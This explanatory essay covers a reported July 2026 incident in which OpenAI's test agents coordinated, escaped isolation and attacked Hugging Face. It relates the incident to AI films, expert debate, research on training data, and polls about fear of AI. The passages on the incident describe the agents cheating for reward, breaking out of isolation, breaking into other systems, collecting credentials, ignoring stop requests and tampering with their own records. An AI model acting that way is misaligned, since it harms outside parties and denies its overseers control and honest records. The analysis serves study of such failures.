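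Each task in the test required an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

Many agents soon worked out what their flags were without using the flaw. They had also read a research paper about the test that led them to expect the scorer to check how they had found the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could try to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

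This differs from the first explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and in its August report OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. One motive could have led to the other, since an agent that fails to find an answer may start to study the scorer instead. But METR's explanation fits the attack itself better, because many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution.

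METR's evidence has limits too. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with AI companies affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

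Both reports rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the notes that a model writes while it works. When the investigators write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are usually summarising these notes. The notes help explain why one action followed another, but they don't show that the agent felt anything. A model can also leave out of its notes things that influenced it.

### Does learning change a machine's goals?

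In films, a machine that learns often acquires an aim that nobody gave it. In *Short Circuit*, Number 5 learns about death and refuses to be a weapon. The robot at the wall could never do this, because learning changed only the values of its moves and left the reward as the designer had written it.

The July incident falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the scoring code, had become more common as training went on. Training reinforced this behaviour because OpenAI rewarded success and cheating sometimes led to success, though OpenAI had not set out to teach its models to cheat. By the time of the July tests, the model probably already tended to look for ways around difficult tasks.

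OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the messages. It had trained agents to work together on some tasks, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone.

Some agents' aims also shifted during the test. They began helping the group with projects that did not advance their own tasks, and one noted that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, and paused. It carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

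This second kind of change may not have been learning in the sense of adjusting a model's weights, its stored numbers, because a test normally leaves those unchanged. The text in front of each agent did change, and now included hundreds of requests and suggestions from other agents. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet sets its robots' chips to read-only so that their behaviour won't drift. The same precaution would not have helped OpenAI much, because an agent with frozen weights can still read other agents' messages.

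### Does the machine have to be conscious?

Goode found a plot in *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* in which consciousness is the turning point, and parts of the July record would fit easily into it. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it came across the others, and several described themselves as a "collective".

A language model learns to write from human text, and people write "OH MY GOD!" when they are excited, so the model could produce those words whether or not it felt any excitement. OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns, none of which requires an inner life: cheating to get a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission and adopting the goals of other agents.

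This doesn't prove that the agents had no experiences, a question the investigators weren't trying to answer. But it means the agents' behaviour can be explained without an awakening like those in the films. Someone who waits for signs of consciousness before worrying about a machine would have missed every warning in this case. Mistaking excited messages for an awakening might also lead people to worry about the wrong thing.

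### How sudden was it?

Skynet starts a nuclear war 25 days after it is switched on, and Colossus goes beyond human mathematics within hours. In the real case, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face came 60 days later, on 11 July. In between, agents reached the internet without permission in late May, gained control of an internal software service in late June and overloaded it on 4 July.

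An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. They had the service rebuilt, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

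The original *Westworld* is a better guide to machines that learn than *The Terminator*, because its robots fail in small ways before they kill anyone, and a staff member sees the faults spreading.

Once the attack had begun, however, more agents joined quickly. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were involved early on 11 July. The share rose to more than 90% later that day, after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's computers.

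Wiener had predicted that machines would act faster than people could understand what they were doing, as happened here. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and had cut the agents off by 13 July. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The investigators then needed several visits and a great deal of computing to reconstruct what the agents had done in less than a week.

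### Malice or a badly stated objective?

The agents harmed Hugging Face while pursuing another goal, and do not seem to have been hostile to it. Adrien Carreira, who works there and helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. In this respect the agents resembled Colossus and the computer in *WarGames* more than Skynet.

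Specification gaming does not fully describe this behaviour, and the parked robot is too simple a comparison. That robot got a perfect score by doing exactly what its reward function rewarded. The agents could also have got a perfect score, but they missed it because they acted as though the scorer were stricter than it was. OpenAI notes that the agents' efforts did not improve their results.

More accurately, training had given the agents strong incentives to succeed and few to give up. OpenAI's planned remedies suggest this, since they would reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

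The agents also differ from the genies and charms in Wiener's stories, which take a wish literally. METR found that agents commonly recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and unethical, before they joined in. An agent that took its task literally would have had no reason to consider whether an attack was allowed. In their notes, the agents gave two main reasons for joining: the group's research would be useful, and they were inclined to help their "peers". A clearer statement of the task would not have stopped them, which makes this worse than a misunderstanding.

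Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of it small in scale, and found that agents showed interest in it in at least 20%. Their notes on tampering only discussed fooling the automatic scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring, but a tampered record can also mislead a person who reads it later.

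Not every agent took part. OpenAI quotes one that described the attack as "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Another told a fellow agent that, without explicit consent, it should not email a dataset's owner through a system the agents had exploited. In a film, such agents would be the heroes, like Sonny in *I, Robot*. The agents that objected had the same training as many of the attackers, and it is unclear why they behaved differently.

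Samuel would also have found support in the incident. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the protections it applies to its public products. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is less impressive because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind. People had decided which safeguards to leave off, so they share the blame with the agents.

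### Metal bodies and software

The agents of July 2026 were software in data centres and looked nothing like the Terminator's metal skeleton, which is the image most people have of a machine uprising. The films are less misleading about this than their posters, because HAL, Colossus, VIKI and Skynet are all computers that give orders to other machines or control the equipment around them.

Having no body changes what a machine can do. The designer of the robot at the wall can list its three possible actions. OpenAI thought it had drawn up a similar list for its agents by isolating them from each other and from the internet, but it had missed the actions made possible by undiscovered flaws in the software around them. The agents extended their range of action by finding these flaws, which a robot vacuum cleaner can't do.

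Software can also run in many copies at once. Films usually show one machine with a name and a voice, since audiences need a villain they can recognise. METR describes hundreds of agents dividing up work, with coordinators handing out assignments and other agents passing them on. The agents did not act as a single mind with a plan, and they got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop and sometimes argued about tactics. Even so, METR believes that together they achieved things that one agent of similar ability could not have, however long it ran.

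We can't infer much from this about robots with bodies. A warehouse robot may run on a similar kind of network, but it can work only as fast as its motors allow, and people can see if it leaves the building.

### Would it resist being switched off?

HAL kills to avoid disconnection, and Skynet launches its missiles when its operators try to shut it down. Screenwriters usually present this as fear of death, but a machine could resist being shut down without feeling fear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine with almost any aim has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't pursue the aim otherwise.

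There is some evidence for this in software. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that some language models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. A few models sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

By contrast, METR found that in the July incident some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that the group could get information. Some crashed as a result. Other agents looked for recruits among those with little time left, sometimes putting heavy pressure on them. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent noted that it had no permissions and would wait.

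Russell's reasoning can explain this too. If staying switched on matters only because it helps with an aim, an agent should let itself crash when that helps more. A machine that seeks to survive at all costs would be more like a person, and easier to write a film about. An agent that sacrifices itself for a shared project may be harder to contain, because switching off one copy does little to stop the project.

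The incident can't show how the agents would have reacted to an announced shutdown, because it was not a test of one. OpenAI's practical difficulty was the one Wiener described. It could have stopped the runs at any time, but it did not know until 19 July that it needed to.

### What experts think the films get wrong

Experts who consider the films misleading tend to object to the motive the films give the machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories about dangerous AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, tyrants exist because natural selection shaped a particular species of primate to compete for dominance. He argues that intelligence does not have to come with a desire to dominate, and that an engineer has no reason to add one. He places HAL in a long line of imagined disasters, from Pandora to the Y2K bug.

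In a 2017 *Scientific American* article, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz argued that people should worry less about defiant machines than about the humans who give them orders. They have programmed small robots to refuse some commands, such as an order to walk off the edge of a table. On this view, a robot that always obeys would also obey a thief, so the films are wrong to treat disobedience as the start of a disaster.

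Russell agrees with Pinker about the motive but not about the danger. He has written that the main concern is a machine that is good at making decisions but has an objective that leaves out something people care about, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He thinks the more capable a machine is, the more damage a poorly chosen objective will do. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. Russell and Pinker both contributed essays to *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection about Wiener's ideas, and Russell's title, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", comes from Wiener's 1960 article.

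The main dispute is whether a machine can become hard to control without any desire for control. Pinker's argument is strong against Skynet but much weaker against Colossus, which takes over the world to prevent war. The July agents are an awkward case for him. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and other things that might be useful later. An ordinary aim and a belief that more access would help can explain this behaviour, even though it looks like a pursuit of power.

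Pinker could fairly reply that he denied only that domineering behaviour is inevitable in an intelligent system. The refusals by some agents and the large effect of ChatGPT's usual safeguards both support his view. If the behaviour varies that much with the instructions and software around a model, it doesn't follow from intelligence alone. Russell would probably answer that he never called it inevitable either, and that the hard part is making sure, before a machine is running, that it won't behave this way.

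The incident also partly supports Briggs and Scheutz's argument. The agent that went ahead when it saw the word "GO" did harm by obeying and should have refused. But the order came from another machine, so a rule against devious human masters would not have covered it.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The reports support the idea that agents can get past controls that their makers trusted, but six days of reading transcripts can't establish whether there will be another warning before something worse happens.

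### When stories become training data

Pinker's argument assumes that a machine cannot pick up human ambitions because it did not evolve, but a language model can pick them up by learning from what people write.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels, film reviews and newspaper articles in which an AI lies to its makers or turns on them. Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful AI assistant. If most of the pretraining text about AI assistants portrays them as sinister, the model may have learned to predict sinister behaviour from the character it is supposed to play. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers or users want.

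Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The researchers wrote artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly and others about AI systems behaving well, and added extra documents of one kind or the other to some models' training text.

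Tice and colleagues found that models trained on more text about misbehaving AI behaved noticeably worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The researchers describe their work as the first controlled study of how such text affects models' behaviour, and recommend that developers consider these effects when choosing text for pretraining.

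Stories about AI may influence machines more than they influence film audiences, whose attitudes barely changed in most of the experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the students who saw *Robot and Frank* watched one film, while researchers gave the models a concentrated set of documents they had written for the purpose.

That concentration is also the most serious objection to applying the result to fiction. The experiment shows what happens when developers deliberately increase one kind of text, but it is weaker evidence of how much difference existing robot stories make. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have also written a great deal about how AI might go wrong, and the experiment gives no reason to single out screenwriters.

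The models were also small by the standards of 2026. Leading models go through far more training after the first stage, which might weaken the effect further. A misalignment test scores a model's answers rather than acts such as break-ins, and a model that gives a worrying answer might never get the chance to act on it.

OpenAI attributes the July incident to impossible tasks, rewards that reinforced cheating and the influence of other agents. Its explanation doesn't depend on fiction. The agents called themselves a "swarm", and they had probably read some science fiction, but they could have picked up the word without imitating the stories.

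If the effect does turn out to matter in large models, developers could add more accounts of machines that behave well to the training text, as in the experiment, or leave out some accounts of machines that behave badly. Neither would require anyone to stop writing about killer robots. However, a model trained without any accounts of misbehaving AI may be worse at recognising it. Developers will have to decide whether to train the next generation of models on the METR and OpenAI reports, which are long, detailed accounts of AI agents behaving badly.

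## What opinion polls show about fear of losing control

In the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several organisations polled Americans about AI, and most respondents were worried. Large numbers of people had been telling pollsters for years that AI might threaten humanity, so it is hard to tell how much of this worry the incident caused without comparing the new figures with earlier ones.

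### Polls before 2026

The European Commission polled people across the European Union about robots several times between 2012 and 2017. In 2012, 70% had a generally positive view of robots, compared with 64% in late 2014, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Europeans were cautious about robots in healthcare, elder care and driving over this period, according to a summary by Pauketat and colleagues.

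A 2016 British Science Association survey found that 36% of the British public believed the development of AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, and 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Michael Szollosy, who wrote the Robohub article, remarked that the 36% who felt threatened and the 64% who liked robots in 2014 account for just about everyone, though he warned that such comparisons are very rough. The two figures come from different populations, and a person can like robots and still think that AI might wipe people out.

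In the United States, the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asked a nationally representative sample in 2021 whom AI might harm. Pauketat and colleagues report that 51% thought it might harm them personally, 65% future generations and 69% people in the US. These worries had increased by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. That is 12 points above the British figure for 2016, but the difference could be due to the country or the wording as easily as to the seven years between the surveys.

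The polling company YouGov provides a better record, having repeatedly asked people how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When | US adults polled | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The first result is from a YouGov report, the second from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the third from a MarketingProfs article. Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov's comparison of a March poll with a later one.

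A fall of ten points is too large to be chance in samples of this size. It happened while AI systems were improving, so public fear doesn't simply rise with their abilities. News coverage may matter more. The April 2023 poll came just after several leading researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023).

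In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In late 2024, concern was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than among others, though many Americans who claim to understand AI do badly when tested on it.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The highest figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reports that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. According to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, the pollsters questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage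 points.

Quinnipiac also asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Of those asked, 52% chose humans, 33% chose the agents, and most of the rest had no opinion.

Quinnipiac's question made people choose between two fears, so the third of Americans who chose AI acting by itself may not be the only ones afraid of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because someone can worry about AI acting by itself and still consider the other danger greater.

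In a poll for Politico, the firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline overstates the result, because people who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified.

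In the same poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The poll took place within days of a public call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. Some respondents' other answers may therefore have been a reaction to his warning rather than to anything an AI agent had done.

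In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll about the pace of AI development. The Associated Press report, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), gives the answers as 64% too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, though people can want this without being afraid.

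The reporters also spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. He brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But his main concern was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Someone who read only his remark about the film might miss this more ordinary fear.

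### How the wording changes the answer

In 2026, American pollsters asked about extinction in at least these ways:

| Poll | Question, in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was |
| Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% were concerned |

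The figures in the last column nearly triple in four months, but the polls asked different questions, so it is impossible to judge whether fear rose as much. To say that extinction is likely, a person probably has to put the chance at more than half. To be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, she might need to put it at only one in a hundred, since the outcome would be so bad. A voter whose beliefs never changed could easily have said no in June and yes in September.

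The headline figure also depends on which answers are counted. If Politico had reported only the people who called the risk significant or almost certain, its figure would have been 37%, close to the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because a person might be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting that it will.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 25% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't list it as a top issue. About 2% thought so and did list it. "Don't care" seems too harsh, since some voters may doubt that politicians can do much about it, or may have to worry about rent first. But the result suggests that many people who have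 this fear don't feel it very strongly.

Responses may also depend on whether the question names AI. In April 2023, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. Because AI is a technology, the broader question should draw at least as much concern, but the figure was lower. Fear may have fallen between the polls, or people may find a named threat easier to imagine than an unnamed one.

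A middle option can change a result even more. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026) found that only 39% believe AI does more harm than good, but it also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% did. Many of those 52% would have had to choose between good and harm in Quinnipiac's poll.

Questions about the pace of development have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February 2026, almost the same as the 64% in the October poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the published October answers add up to almost 100% without such people. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% of Pew's respondents (63 out of 84) thought AI was moving too quickly, compared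 with 65% in October. The polls therefore appear to show either no change or a fall of ten points. Neither conclusion is safe, because people who are unsure may pick "about right" when they have to choose.

### Did opinion move after the summer's incidents?

Few pollsters have asked the same question before and after, as they must to find out whether opinion changed. YouGov's question about the end of the human race would be ideal, but YouGov does not appear to have published a result for it since July 2026. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure to compare with its 73%.

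Quinnipiac did repeat its question about harm in people's day-to-day lives:

- 44% expected more harm than good in April 2025;
- 55% did in March 2026;
- 53% did in late September 2026.

The first two figures appear in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, which gives the March sample as 1,397 adults. Quinnipiac describes the September result as little changed. If the March poll had a margin of error similar to September's, the real change between the two polls could have been from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large increase is unlikely.

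The clear rise came before the break-in. In March, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described Americans as increasingly turning against AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

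These figures are evidence against the idea that the incident turned the public against AI in general, but they are much weaker evidence about fear of losing control. A woman who reads that AI agents broke into a company's computers may become more afraid of what AI will do in ten years but still expect it to help her with her tax return, in which case she would give Quinnipiac the same answer as before.

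Rutgers also repeated a question about whether people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Overall confidence was 46% in both late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The surveys were nearly two years apart, with a change of president in between, so the incident is only one of many possible causes of these shifts. Even so, the results show that a steady national average can hide large, opposing changes among groups.

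A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania may eventually give a better answer. The center put the same core questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second round closed the day before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, so nearly everyone answered without knowing about it. If the center asks those questions again, it will have two sets of answers from before the news and one from after.

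Newly added questions can also make it look as if opinion has changed. Every year Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. Fear that AI would harm the political process came third, and fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. The Greek news site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* gives the shares who were afraid or very afraid as 51.9% and 49.7%, respectively.

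Gazzetta reports that the researchers added questions about AI in 2026, though it goes too far in calling them the first. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) had already found that 49.2% of Americans feared AI replacing people in the workforce. That fear was almost as common in 2025 as the seventh-ranked fear was in 2026, but it missed the top ten because a fear's rank also depends on how common other fears are. Fear of corrupt officials, which ranked first in 2026, fell from 69.1% in 2025 to 61.1% in 2026.

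Chapman's survey can't show an effect of the summer's events because its researchers questioned 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April. They found that people who used AI at least once a week were less likely to fear its effect on politics than people who never used it (46% against 55%). Using AI may reassure people, or frightened people may avoid it.

### Robots with bodies

All the American polls described so far were about AI, which for most people probably means software. A July 2026 survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy was about physical robots, and respondents seem to have had much less dramatic concerns. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Americans expected robots to start taking other people's jobs within five years. Most would be comfortable with robots in a supermarket's stock room or loading dock, but only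 39% with robots at the self-checkout.

People preferred robots in a loading dock to robots at a checkout, although a loading dock robot is probably heavier and more dangerous. They seem to dislike meeting robots face to face, or watching them do work they used to see a person do, more than they worry about safety. Steve Weber, a partner at Breakwater, said that robotics still felt "a little bit distant" to people. Capelouto gives no sample size, so small differences in the results would not mean much.

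The belief that robots will replace somebody else is not new. In the 2014 European survey, 36% thought a robot could do their job, but only 4% thought it could replace them completely. The British Science Association's 2016 results suggest that people judge robots by the task. In that survey, 62% would not trust a robot to fly a commercial aircraft, whereas 45% wanted robots to fly unmanned military aircraft. Unmanned aircraft have nobody on board, although people on the ground might still object to them.

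Wording also matters in polls about physical robots. In 2013, 90% of respondents in a British survey said they would be uncomfortable with a robot caring for children or elderly parents. Three years later, 49% wanted robots to do domestic tasks for elderly or disabled people. Szollosy thought this might be a sign of progress, but it could equally reflect the change in question from caring for people to doing housework.

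### Japan, China and Russia

Research comparing countries has given little support to the common claim that the Japanese fear robots less than Westerners do because they grew up with friendly robots such as the comic-book hero Astro Boy. If true, the claim would be good evidence that stories shape attitudes. In a 2007 study, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale to 467 people from seven countries. Japanese participants were not especially positive about robots, and the Americans were the least negative. In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had more experience with robots, but on an indirect test both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

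Neither study used a national sample. Bartneck and colleagues recruited many of their participants through online groups for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and an American who buys a robot dog may be more unusual than a Japanese person who does. Both studies also predate modern chatbots. They cast doubt on the stereotype that the Japanese are unusually relaxed about robots, but they do not establish the opposite. Many Japanese viewers also expressed fears after watching videos of humanlike robots, which is another reason to doubt the stereotype.

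People can also feel strongly both for and against robots. In *Robots are friends as well as foes*, Dang and Liu (2021) studied this ambivalence in the United States and China. They found that people had mixed feelings about robots that seemed to have minds, a finding that Pauketat and colleagues also cite. Most polls can't detect this ambivalence, because someone who is both very hopeful and very frightened may choose the middle of a scale, as may someone who has never thought about robots. Szollosy made a related point about the British figures. If half the public is worried, it could mean either that most people have mixed feelings or that the country is split into two camps.

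The most direct question about losing control comes from Russia. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the research company Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 18% called them definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified and 31% exaggerated. The newspaper gives the total who called them justified as "more than 60%", but the first two figures add up to 59%.

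This result and Quinnipiac's 73% don't show that Russians are less afraid than Americans, because the polls asked different questions. Russians judged whether a fear of losing control was reasonable, while Americans reported their own concern about extinction. Comparing groups within each poll is safer. In Russia, the share who called the fears justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The October poll in the United States found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60.

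American polls disagree about whether younger or older adults are more worried about AI. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults, which suggests that younger adults are slightly less worried. If two polls in one country can disagree about this, a difference between two countries may not mean much either.

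### Control without learning

Pollsters have asked whether AI will harm people, act by itself, take jobs or advance too fast. None of the polls described here included a question about whether people fear a machine more because it learned its behaviour. The Searchlight poll included a question about how people thought AI had learned to write, but its published results do not show whether those who knew the answer were more or less frightened.

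The two beliefs could be related in either direction. Someone who thinks that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules may fear the people who own it rather than the machine itself, and would probably be among the 52% who told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm. Someone who knows that nobody wrote the rules might be more likely to join the 33%, but might also know enough about the safeguards, or about who decides to switch them off, to remain more concerned about people.

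"Control" is also an unclear word in these polls. Of the eight in ten Americans who want AI to stay under human control, some may be thinking of a machine that ignores its off switch, while others may want somebody other than the AI companies to be in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly would not do much to reassure people who feel this way.

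Theusch, like the people in Cave and colleagues' British survey, seems to have been thinking of his own lack of influence. After mentioning the Terminator, he said there was nothing he could do "to control it" and added, "It's going to evolve." He may have meant that the machines would change themselves, or only that the future would arrive whether he liked it or not.
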